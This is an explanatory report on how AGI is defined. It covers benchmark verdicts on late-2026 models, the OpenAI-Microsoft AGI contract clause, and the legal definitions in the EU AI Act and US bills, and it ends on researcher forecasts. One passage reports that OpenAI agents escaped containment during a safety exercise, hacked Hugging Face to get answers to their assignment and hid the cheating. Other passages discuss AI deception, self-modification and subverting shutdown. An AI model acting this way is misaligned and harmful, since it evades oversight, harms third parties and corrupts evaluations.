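| Skill acquisition | Learning unfamiliar tasks efficiently | Not AGI |
| Deflationary | No single measure | Declines to give a yes-or-no answer |

Comparing a model to a "well-educated adult" can mean that it outperforms such a person on selected tasks or that it matches their whole range of abilities, which helps to explain the split. The claim sounds like the second, but its evidence supports only the first. A defender might reply that the stricter definitions are too demanding, since a system that does most of an educated adult's job is impressive even if its memory is poor. Aguilera Briones considers that a legitimate argument for choosing the looser definition, as long as people make it openly.

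The main limitation is that Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, designed the criteria and did all the scoring. The central result held under a different grouping of the definitions, but that grouping was also the author's own. Nobody has yet tested whether independent raters would give the same scores. The evidence is also out of date for skill acquisition, where the verdict relied on a best competition score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2. That score has since risen to 91%.

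### Verdicts on the models of late 2026

With newer evidence, the leading models get different verdicts under five definitions:

| Definition of AGI | Verdict | Main evidence | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: almost all human cognitive tasks, by the standards used for people | Met | Conversation, expert-level problem solving and new mathematical proofs | Reliability in unfamiliar situations, which critics require |
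| *A Definition of AGI*: 100% across ten abilities | Unknown | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025 | A score for any newer model, especially for storing memories |
| ARC Prize: learning any human skill as efficiently as a person | Unproven, but very strong on one kind of game | Astra's 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | Tests of many other skills, and an agreed measure of efficiency |
| DeepMind's levels: a percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks | Exceptional or better in mathematics, but overall level unknown | Proofs of long-standing conjectures | Human comparisons on a broad set of tasks, and a fixed share that a system must pass |
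| OpenAI: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Not shown | 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index | A representative sample of paid work |

The models clearly qualify as AGI only under the definition used by Chen and colleagues. Important evidence is missing for the other four definitions, so new tests could change those verdicts. People can also agree on the facts and still reach different verdicts. Chen and colleagues could accept every result in the table, including the failures at freelance work, and still call the models AGI, because they don't require a system to be profitable or good at everything.

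### Which disagreements tests could settle

The memory question is among the easiest to test. Assessors could teach a model new facts and procedures, then compare its performance a week later with that of educated adults. They could report the results with and without saved notes, as ARC Prize did with its two harnesses, but people would still have to agree on whether the notes count as part of the system.

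Tests could also settle much of the dispute over generality. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that models become unreliable when a situation differs slightly from the benchmark, lose track of long tasks and depend on people to correct them. Independent testers could check these claims by giving models and professionals unfamiliar projects lasting several weeks and changing the goals halfway through. If the models did as well as the professionals, one of the main objections to Chen and colleagues would be much weaker. Testing models on a representative sample of paid work would similarly help settle whether they meet OpenAI's definition, provided everyone first agreed whether "most" refers to hours, jobs or wages.

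Test scores from 2026 can't confirm or refute Greg Brockman's remark at Astra's launch, "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads it as a historical claim that may become clear only in retrospect, much as the first smartphone began an era even though it lacked most of the features of later ones.

Other disagreements are about what to compare or what the question means, and better test scores would not resolve them. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, argue that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, so beating an individual on a test is the wrong standard. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the question that Chen and colleagues ask more than to their answer, and notes that they slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

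The same is true of Maudlin's and Vannacci's views, because they depend on how a system produces its answers. Research into models' inner workings could help with Maudlin's objection, because it might show whether models solve problems in a similar way to people. It would help less with Vannacci's, since a fuller account of the mechanism would leave even less of a model's behavior to attribute to intelligence.

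*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) takes the most extreme position, arguing that AGI is impossible because mathematics cannot adequately model the systems engineers would need to reproduce. It holds that rising benchmark scores are not evidence against this, so someone who accepts the argument could see a model pass every test in the table and still deny that it was AGI. A critic would have to find a flaw in the argument about mathematical models to change that person's mind.

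## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For almost seven years, a decision on whether OpenAI had reached AGI could have been worth billions of dollars to OpenAI and Microsoft. Under a July 2019 agreement, OpenAI licensed Microsoft only technology short of AGI, so reaching AGI would limit Microsoft's rights. The companies changed this condition more than once and dropped it in April 2026. They published some of its terms in outline, and journalists reported others from confidential documents.

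### The charter and the 2019 contract

In OpenAI's charter, a public statement of principles dated 9 April 2018, the term AGI covers "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". At the time OpenAI was a non-profit laboratory, and the definition explained its mission of making sure that AGI benefits everyone. OpenAI also promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start helping it if the rival came close to building AGI first, which would typically mean a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements and named no outside judge.

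In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) explained that it needed money for computing but thought building a product would distract it, so it planned to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any particular technology.

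Brockman's announcement described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one human. This is far more demanding than the charter's definition, because a system could outperform ordinary workers at most jobs without matching Marie Curie in chemistry.

The contract stayed confidential until 2026, when it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The 36-page document defines AGI in almost exactly the charter's words, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*, but it refers to "a highly autonomous system" where the charter has "systems". If both definitions are read literally, ten specialised programs that together outperformed people at most work could satisfy the charter's but not the contract's.

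According to a Financial Times report summarised by The Decoder, the clause was originally meant to keep a potentially very powerful technology out of commercial use. OpenAI's board had the right to declare AGI in consultation with Microsoft, an arrangement that the technology writer M.G. Siegler calls a huge conflict of interest. Microsoft had an interest in a narrow interpretation of "AGI", because a broad one would have denied it access to more of OpenAI's technology.

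But OpenAI also had a reason not to use its power, because cutting Microsoft off early would have put further investment at risk. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* includes an October 2020 text in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Musk that OpenAI could not compete with DeepMind "without many billions of dollars" and that Microsoft still seemed the best source. Microsoft put in another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026).

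### The profit test of 2023

In December 2024 the news site The Information, citing documents OpenAI had distributed to investors, reported that a 2023 agreement between the companies set a financial condition for achieving AGI. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with "the ability to generate the maximum total profits" due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft (quoted in Willison 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). OpenAI had capped these investors' returns, and the documents put the total at about $100 billion.

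Later summaries differ on what this meant. Digital Watch's *AGI linked to profits in Microsoft and OpenAI agreement* treats the profits as the only benchmark. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes them as an addition to the charter's wording, so a system would have to meet both conditions. Both summaries omit the word "ability". With that word included, a system might count as AGI before it had earned any of the money. A test of actual profits would have been many years away, since OpenAI did not expect to make an annual profit until 2029.

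Two hypothetical systems show why these details matter. The first does office work and outperforms people at 90% of cognitive jobs, or about 56% of all American jobs (0.9 × 62%). Six competitors sell equally good systems, so prices fall until its developer makes only $2 billion a year. The second can only design patented drugs, but it earns its developer $25 billion a year.

| System | Charter wording alone | Profit test alone | Both conditions |
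|---|---|---|---|
| Office system | AGI | Not AGI for 50 years, if profits stay the same | Not AGI for 50 years |
| Drug designer | Not AGI, because it does a tiny share of all work | AGI within four years | Not AGI |

The office system is much closer to what most people mean by AGI, but it does badly on the profit test because customers get most of the benefit. If its competitors went out of business and its profits rose to $50 billion a year, it would pass in two years without any change to the software. Someone could argue that it always had the "ability" to earn $100 billion and that only competition prevented it. The reported wording does not settle this or set a deadline for earning the money.

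The $100 billion figure depended more on what OpenAI had promised its early investors than on what its software could do. If OpenAI had promised them half as much, the same software would have needed to earn only half as much to count as AGI. In planning documents from early 2023, Microsoft targeted a $92 billion return on its investments, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). That is close to the reported threshold, although it comes from a different set of documents. On this evidence, the profit test probably protected Microsoft from losing access before OpenAI could pay it back.

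It is less clear how much access Microsoft stood to lose. A source told The Information that Microsoft would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030. The Information later reported the same date, but added that OpenAI could move to cut off access earlier if its board decided that AI could outsmart humans.

### The expert panel of October 2025

By late 2024 the companies were renegotiating Microsoft's equity stake, its exclusive position as cloud provider and its 20% share of OpenAI's revenue, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone*. OpenAI also wanted to convert its business from non-profit to for-profit and needed Microsoft's support.

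The Wall Street Journal, as summarised by OODA Loop, reported that Altman and other OpenAI executives thought they were close to being able to declare AGI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach that benchmark, and Microsoft was pushing to remove the AGI clause.

The companies signed a non-binding memorandum in September 2025 (Microsoft, 2025) and a full agreement in October. Under the published terms (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. The panel could therefore stop OpenAI from declaring AGI too early, but neither the panel nor Microsoft could start the process.

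The agreement also greatly reduced the clause's original role. Microsoft could now use OpenAI's models through 2032 even if OpenAI built them after reaching AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". The trigger mainly affected money and exclusivity, and six months later the companies changed those terms too:

| Right or payment | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
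| Exclusivity of Microsoft's rights | Until AGI | Ended |
| Exclusive sale of OpenAI's API on Azure, Microsoft's cloud | Until AGI | Ended |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not announced |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

(An API is the interface through which other companies' software uses a model.)

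OpenAI still had an interest in a broad reading of AGI, because verified AGI would end its payments and let it sell through other cloud providers. Microsoft still had an interest in a narrow reading, but its stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI reduced the conflict. For every dollar OpenAI stopped paying, Microsoft would have lost a dollar of revenue but gained about 27 cents through its shares. A declaration of AGI would also have freed Microsoft from limits on the computing power for any model it built with OpenAI's technology in pursuit of AGI.

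The panel addressed the board's conflict of interest, but The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* points out that the companies did not disclose the panel's members, its criteria or the definition it would apply. Altman and Nadella made clear in a joint podcast that they did not share a definition themselves. The Decoder also quotes Altman calling AGI "not a super useful term" two months before the agreement.

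### From "unchanged" to no trigger

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI announced new funding and partners, including Amazon, which planned to invest $50 billion and distribute OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents. In a joint statement the same day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that none of this changed their partnership, and that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached remained the same. Because they did not publish the definition, outsiders could not tell whether it used the 2019 wording, the profit test or both.

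Two months later, on 27 April, the companies amended the agreement again. The announcement does not contain the term "AGI". OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Willison inferred from that phrase that the clause was dead, as did Field in *Microsoft and OpenAI's famed AGI agreement is dead*.

Brockman confirmed this in September, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Under the October terms, a formal declaration would have been the first step towards ending OpenAI's payments and Microsoft's exclusivity. By September, Brockman could welcome reporters to "the AGI era" without starting that process.

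Under the amendment, OpenAI can no longer end its payments to Microsoft early by reaching AGI, but the total is now capped. The Information reported the cap as $38 billion, according to GeekWire. If the rate is still 20%, OpenAI will reach the cap after $190 billion of revenue. Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights, but a panel can no longer cut off the payments.

### Did vagueness make the deal possible?

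On one reading, the loose definition of AGI in 2019 let OpenAI see the clause as a safeguard and Microsoft see it as a remote contingency. Neither company had to persuade the other, because they were working together on models that nobody would call AGI. Once the models improved, the loose definition gave the companies grounds for dispute.

The evidence for the first half is weaker than it looks. The Information reports that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the clause in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. That explains why they accepted the clause, but it has little to do with the wording. They might also have accepted a precise clause, such as one ending the licence when a machine could pass every professional exam in the United States, if they had thought that was a fantasy too.

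Changing expectations about AGI can also explain much of the later conflict, since a clause can become intolerable to one party even if both agree on what it means. For example, if losing its rights would have cost Microsoft $50 billion, raising its estimate of the chance of AGI during the contract from 1% to 40% would have raised the clause's expected cost from $0.5 billion to $20 billion.

The vague definition of AGI probably helped OpenAI. A board that wanted to keep a dangerous technology off the market could not know in 2019 what that technology would look like, so a broad definition let it decide later. A definition based on a list of exams might have missed the systems that worried the board most.

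The second half of the claim has better support. The reported profit test suggests that by 2023 at least one side wanted something more concrete than the charter's wording. The panel makes sense only if the companies expected to disagree about whether AGI had arrived. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* predicted that the agreement's opacity would almost inevitably lead to a contract dispute.

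The clause may have been unworkable, but the companies renegotiated it before any panel had to apply it. A better definition would have solved only part of the problem. If AGI had meant a score of 90% on one named exam, nobody could have disputed whether a system had passed, but an investor would still not have known whether OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would stop in 2027 or 2035. A fixed date removes both kinds of uncertainty, and the companies moved from AGI to fixed dates in both October and April.

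### Cloud contracts, fundraising and a share listing

The rival explanation is that the companies changed their agreement for ordinary commercial reasons, and changed the AGI clause along with the other terms. OpenAI needed more computing power and money than Microsoft alone would provide, and terms that future shareholders could understand.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI was discussing whether to drop the AGI clause so that Microsoft would keep investing. Altman said around the same time that OpenAI had not expected to become a product company or to need so much capital, and would have "picked a different structure" if it had. Digital Watch linked the renegotiation to a possible share listing. The October agreement removed constraints on OpenAI's fundraising, according to ITPro's *Microsoft gives OpenAI restructuring plans the green light*. It also ended Microsoft's right of first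 refusal to provide OpenAI's computing. In return, OpenAI committed to buying another $250 billion of Azure services.

Foley (2026) writes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that the April amendment seemed to give Microsoft's official approval to OpenAI's existing cloud deals with Google and Amazon. Microsoft had hinted at disputing the Amazon deal but took no legal action. It also had a reason to want OpenAI to find other customers and investors. OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion, which Microsoft would collect only if OpenAI could pay.

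OpenAI would have needed most of the April terms even without an AGI clause, because it could not sell all its products through Amazon while Azure had exclusive rights to some of them. The companies also made the payments independent of technological progress, though they could have ended Azure's exclusivity and still let the payments end at AGI. A planned listing explains that term better than cloud competition does, because a company preparing to sell shares has to tell buyers what it owes and for how long.

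The two explanations also overlap, since a stock market listing makes a vague trigger more damaging. On the public evidence, fear of a dispute over AGI best explains the panel, and commercial pressure best explains most of the April amendment.

The negotiating drafts would be the most useful further evidence. Evidence that the companies tried and failed to write criteria for the panel between October and April would strongly support the explanation based on vagueness. That explanation would be weaker if they never tried, or if one side offered a precise test and the other still insisted on a date. A draft that removed the AGI trigger before Amazon became involved would suggest that the trigger was itself a problem, while one that removed it only in exchange for the payment cap would suggest that it was a bargaining chip.

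Bankers could also value OpenAI under three sets of terms: the clause as written, a precise AGI test and a fixed date. The difference between the first two valuations would measure the cost of the clause's vagueness, and the difference between the last two the cost of not knowing when AGI will arrive.

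## Legal definitions of general-purpose AI, AGI and superintelligence

OpenAI and Microsoft could rewrite their AGI clause when it no longer suited them, but a law binds people who never agreed to it, and breaking it can lead to a fine or prison. A legal definition therefore has to meet four requirements that a research definition need not. Developers must be able to tell in advance whether the law covers their systems. A regulator must be able to prove in court that a system meets the definition. The definition must be hard to evade. If the law is meant to prevent a disaster, the definition must also apply before the disaster happens.

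Doing all four at once is difficult. A speed limit gives clear notice, and a camera can prove that someone broke it, but a driver who passes a school at 29 mph in thick fog has not broken a limit of 30. A ban on dangerous driving would cover that driver, but the court would have to decide what "dangerous" means.

Legislators have defined advanced AI in four ways. They compare it with humans, list its abilities, choose a measurable proxy such as the computing power used in training, or leave the decision to an agency. Most laws and bills combine several of these.

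### General-purpose AI in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates "general-purpose AI models" and does not use the term AGI. These models display "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into many other products. Companies that provide them have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine those companies since August 2026.

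This definition requires a model to be broad but not to match human performance. A model that drafts letters, translates and writes code can qualify even if skilled people do each task better. "Significant" and "wide" are vague, so in July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines with a proxy. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech does not count, even above that threshold, because its task is too narrow.

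The Act imposes stricter duties on models with "systemic risk", meaning those with "high-impact capabilities". It defines these capabilities by comparison with the most advanced existing models, so the standard rises as the technology improves. The Act presumes that a model meets this standard if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold developers can check their plans against before training starts. The provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold, and can change the threshold unless the European Parliament or the Council objects.

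The International AI Safety Report, prepared with help from experts nominated by about 30 governments, also uses the term "general-purpose AI". An early edition distinguished this from AGI, a term with no universal definition that usually refers to possible future systems. Several existing systems already counted as general-purpose. By using this term, the experts could assess the risks of real products without first agreeing on whether any of them was as intelligent as a person.

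### AGI in the US defence act

AGI entered US federal law through the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026. President Trump signed the act on 18 December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes the annual defence act as one of the few bills that Congress treats as "must-pass", which makes it useful for passing AI provisions.

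Section 1535 requires the secretary of defence to set up a committee of senior officials to study advanced AI, including its path towards AGI and adversaries' progress. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists deadlines of 1 April 2026 for setting up the committee and 31 January 2027 for its report to Congress.

Lawfare notes that the section does not define AGI, but this matters little because the section gives duties only to the government. A poor definition could weaken the committee's report to Congress, but no company would lose a licence and nobody would go to prison. The committee can also change its definition as it learns more. CongressDocket's summary of a different Senate bill, which proposed a similar committee, describes AGI as AI "potentially matching or exceeding human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". The committee could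 legally adopt a similar definition or a much stricter one.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September, defines two kinds of AI for different purposes. It bases companies' duties on a proxy, the amount of computation used to train a system. Anyone who develops an "advanced" system, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). A developer who refused would pay at least $1 million a day.

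The bill also defines "artificial superintelligence", but a system that met this definition would not give its developer any new duties. The programme would study how likely such systems were and propose ways to prevent or manage them, including nationalisation. To count, a system must have three characteristics:

1. It can work autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended environments and with broad objectives.
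2. It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
3. It may be able to change or improve itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control, with "substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

A system also counts if people could "easily" modify it to have all three, so a developer could not escape the definition by switching off an ability that a customer could switch back on. But the bill does not specify how much work counts as "easy". This matters because modest changes to the software around a model, known as its harness, can make a large difference to what the model can do. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example, depended heavily on its harness.

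Some of the bill's other definitions are extremely broad. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions. Taken literally, that includes a chatbot that replies in English after its operator told it to use French. The programme would mainly collect data on such incidents, so the broad wording might only add some useless entries to a database, but it would be a much more serious problem in a criminal law.

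The Energy secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. That gives elected politicians more control than the EU procedure does, and would probably make the definition slower to change.

*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, an assessment by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supports the bill partly because the government would learn about the most advanced systems before companies deployed them. The bill has not become law. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025), the latest action was its referral to the Senate commerce committee on the day Hawley introduced it.

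### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill on 23 September 2026. According to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit superintelligence, defined as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

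The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI, which its official summary defines as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

A third category covers systems that are not yet superintelligent. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns hacking into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical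 or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. The bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displayed any one of the six.

The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, as Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. This bill and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill will both lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends in early January 2027.

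| Text and status | Comparison | Listed abilities | Proxy | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | With the most advanced models, not with humans | None, only a wide range of tasks | More than 10²⁵ operations for presumed systemic risk | The Commission can designate models and change the figure |
| US defence act for fiscal 2026, in force | None | None | None | A committee studies AGI without a statutory definition |
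| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, not passed | Matches or exceeds humans across most domains or tasks | Autonomy and self-modification, both required | More than 10²⁶ operations for "advanced" AI | The Energy secretary can propose a new definition of "advanced" AI |
| Sanders-Casar bill, not passed | Exceeds humans in most domains or tasks | Six precursor traits, any one sufficient | At least 10²⁵ operations for "advanced" AI | A new department writes safety rules and issues charters |

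### Applying the ban to Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, shows how the Sanders-Casar definitions would work in practice.

Fable 5.2 almost certainly counts as "advanced" AI. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 above 10²⁵ operations in 2023, and Fable 5.2 is far more capable, so the pause would apply to work on it.

Whether Fable 5.2 beats humans in most domains or tasks depends on which humans it is compared with, and "human cognitive performance" could refer to professionals or to adults in general. Fable 5.2 matched or beat professionals on fewer than half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. But most adults could not do most of those projects at all, so Fable 5.2 might easily outperform them.

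The words "domains or tasks" cause another difficulty. Suppose a court divides cognitive work into programming, with 600 tasks, and four other domains with 100 tasks each. A system that beats people at every programming task and nothing else outperforms them on 60% of the tasks but in only 20% of the domains. If either count is enough, this specialised program counts as a superintelligence.

No public evidence shows that Fable 5.2 could destroy or disempower humanity. Nobody could test for that ability directly, so a prosecutor would have to infer it from lesser abilities, such as hacking or designing weapons, which the list of precursors already covers.

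Fable 5.2 probably has a precursor trait, the capacity to "greatly" accelerate research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. On those figures, AI alone made progress between 1.5 and 2 times as fast. Lawyers could argue about whether that counts as "greatly". Because the estimate covers Anthropic's models in general, a prosecutor would still have to show that Fable 5.2 itself had the capacity.

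The case against some of OpenAI's agents would be easier to make, because a single incident provides evidence of both hacking and deception. More than a thousand of them escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). They also tried to hide their cheating.

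*Reason* reports that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. Recklessness usually means ignoring a risk that one is aware of, and after METR's estimate, Anthropic could hardly say that it had never considered the possibility.

Fable 5.2 could therefore be illegal even if every expert agreed it was not superintelligent. For current models, the list of precursors matters much more than the definition of superintelligence.

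### Does the bill cover too much?

Del Schlangen makes this objection in the Reason article. When announcing the bill, its sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. The bill lists both traits, so by the sponsors' own description it would outlaw AI that leading companies have already developed. Schlangen also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do instead of for harm they have done.

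The second complaint is weaker than the first. Governments routinely restrict dangerous things before anyone uses them, and few people think the police should wait for a homemade bomb to explode before they act. A law that applied only after an AI system had disempowered humanity would come too late to prevent the harm.

But the first complaint is hard to answer from the text. Roll Call reports that on the day Casar introduced the bill, two months before Schlangen's article, he said that it would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". He was right about the pause, which applies only above 10²⁵ operations, but his statement doesn't address the separate ban on precursor traits, which has no such limit in Schlangen's account. Because the ban covers possession, it could also affect a university that had downloaded a model with one of the traits.

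The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, give another answer in their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, where they say the new agency would "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities" such as subverting shutdown commands or conducting unauthorised cyberattacks. On this reading, a company could keep a model once those capabilities were removed. This might work for weapons design, where developers can leave the relevant data out of training or train the model to refuse requests. It is less promising for AI research, because a model that can write and debug complex software can also write and debug the software that trains AI.

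Supporters can also accept that the bill covers existing systems and argue that it should. The sponsors cited the abilities of today's models as a reason to act, and several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One of them, the Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, told the Associated Press in a personal capacity that the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". For someone who believes that, exempting current models would defeat the bill's purpose. The disagreement is then about how dangerous the models are, and a clearer definition would not resolve it.

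In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" that would ban only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. The existing bill mentions the term once without defining it, so the closest equivalent is its first precursor trait. A narrower bill based on that trait would still cover current systems if they can automate AI research. To exclude them, the bill would need a threshold, such as the share of research that AI does without human help.

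Courts might also find the phrase "could lead to" too vague. In Johnson v. United States (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that named several crimes and then added any other that "presents a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had no reliable way to estimate the risk of a typical case of each crime, or to tell how much risk was enough. A prosecutor relying on "could lead to" would have a similar problem, since nobody knows which abilities lead to superintelligence. A charge based on a listed trait and tests of a real model would be easier to defend, because the Court did not object to laws that apply a risk standard to a person's actual conduct.

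### Where the definitions came from

The clearest case of borrowing is between the two American bills. Sanders and Casar's summary, published on 3 September, before they introduced their bill, covers AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" and AI that someone could easily modify to do so. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill of the previous year covers both in almost identical words. One office may have copied the other, or both may have used the same outside source.

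The September summary borrows words from the Hawley-Blumenthal bill but gives them a different legal effect. Under the bill, a superintelligence must meet three conditions, one of which is matching humans. Under the summary, matching humans is enough. A chatbot that was as good as people at a broad range of tasks, but could neither act alone nor modify itself, would therefore be a superintelligence only under the summary. Self-modification, another of the bill's conditions, becomes a precursor trait that is enough to make a system illegal. The summary also makes superintelligence a crime, whereas the bill makes it a subject for government research.

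The sponsors seem to have noticed that their first wording was too broad. The bill they introduced requires a system to exceed human performance instead of matching it, and in "most" domains or tasks instead of "a broad range". The earlier version would have banned much of what people call AGI. Google DeepMind's Competent level, for example, requires a system to match only the median skilled adult.

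In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom tentatively defined the term as an intellect that "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". The American bills kept this comparison across domains but lowered the threshold. A machine slightly better than people at 51% of tasks would be far below Bostrom's standard, yet it could meet the Sanders-Casar definition. A lower threshold makes sense for a law that has to apply before the danger arrives, but it means that a legislator and a philosopher who both predict "superintelligence" can be describing very different machines.

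The EU's definition resembles one that Stanford researchers wrote in 2021 for "foundation models", which they described as trained on broad data, generally "using self-supervision at scale", and adaptable to many downstream tasks. In the AI Act, self-supervision is only an example of a training method, so developers can't escape the law by switching to another one. EU legislators also exempted models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A scientific definition doesn't need such an exemption, because it describes a kind of model and doesn't determine who has to comply with a law.

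Campaigners have supplied definitions too. ControlAI, a non-profit, drafted a British bill on superintelligence, which it warns could cause human extinction. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill in Parliament, but bills from individual members very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

None of the four EU and US texts uses OpenAI's test of outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work". To prove in court that a system met this test, a regulator would need to compare it with workers across much of the economy, and the system could be dangerous long before it passed.

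## What AGI forecasts put a date on

Many forecasts of AGI leave the predicted event unclear, and others use the term for different events. A forecast needs only an event that people could recognise when it happened, whereas a law on AGI needs a definition that a regulator can apply in court.

Suppose a forecaster called Ruth expects AI to match a typical adult at cognitive tasks in 2028 and experts in 2032. She thinks machines will be able to do most jobs for less than people's wages in 2038, because good robots and cheap computing will take longer. She expects economic growth to jump only in 2047, because firms will need time to reorganise. Each of these events fits somebody's definition of AGI or transformative AI. If one newspaper reported that Ruth expects AGI in 2028 and another that she expects transformative AI in 2047, readers might think one view was optimistic and the other sceptical,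 even though both dates come from the same forecast.

Forecasters can also name the same year while disagreeing about when each milestone will arrive. Ruth and another forecaster, Tom, both say "AGI by 2032", but Tom means a system that matches a typical adult, and he doesn't expect one that matches experts until 2040. He expects the milestones four to eight years later than Ruth does.

Real forecasts can be just as hard to compare. AI Frontiers' *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* notes that Dario Amodei thought a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as early as 2026, while his Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark expected AI smarter than a Nobel laureate in many disciplines by the end of 2026 or 2027. The dates are close, but one system could fulfil Clark's forecast, while Amodei's requires millions of them.

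### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

The best-known dates come from a survey that Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has led since 2016. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues took part, about 15% of those invited. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the answers to two questions about machines that outperform people at everything:

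- **High-level machine intelligence (HLMI)** exists when machines, without human help, can do every task better than people can and at lower cost.
- **Full automation of labour** is reached when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

Both questions came with instructions to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

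| Milestone | 50% date in the 2016 survey | 50% date in the 2022 survey | 50% date in the 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks (HLMI) | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| All occupations | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |

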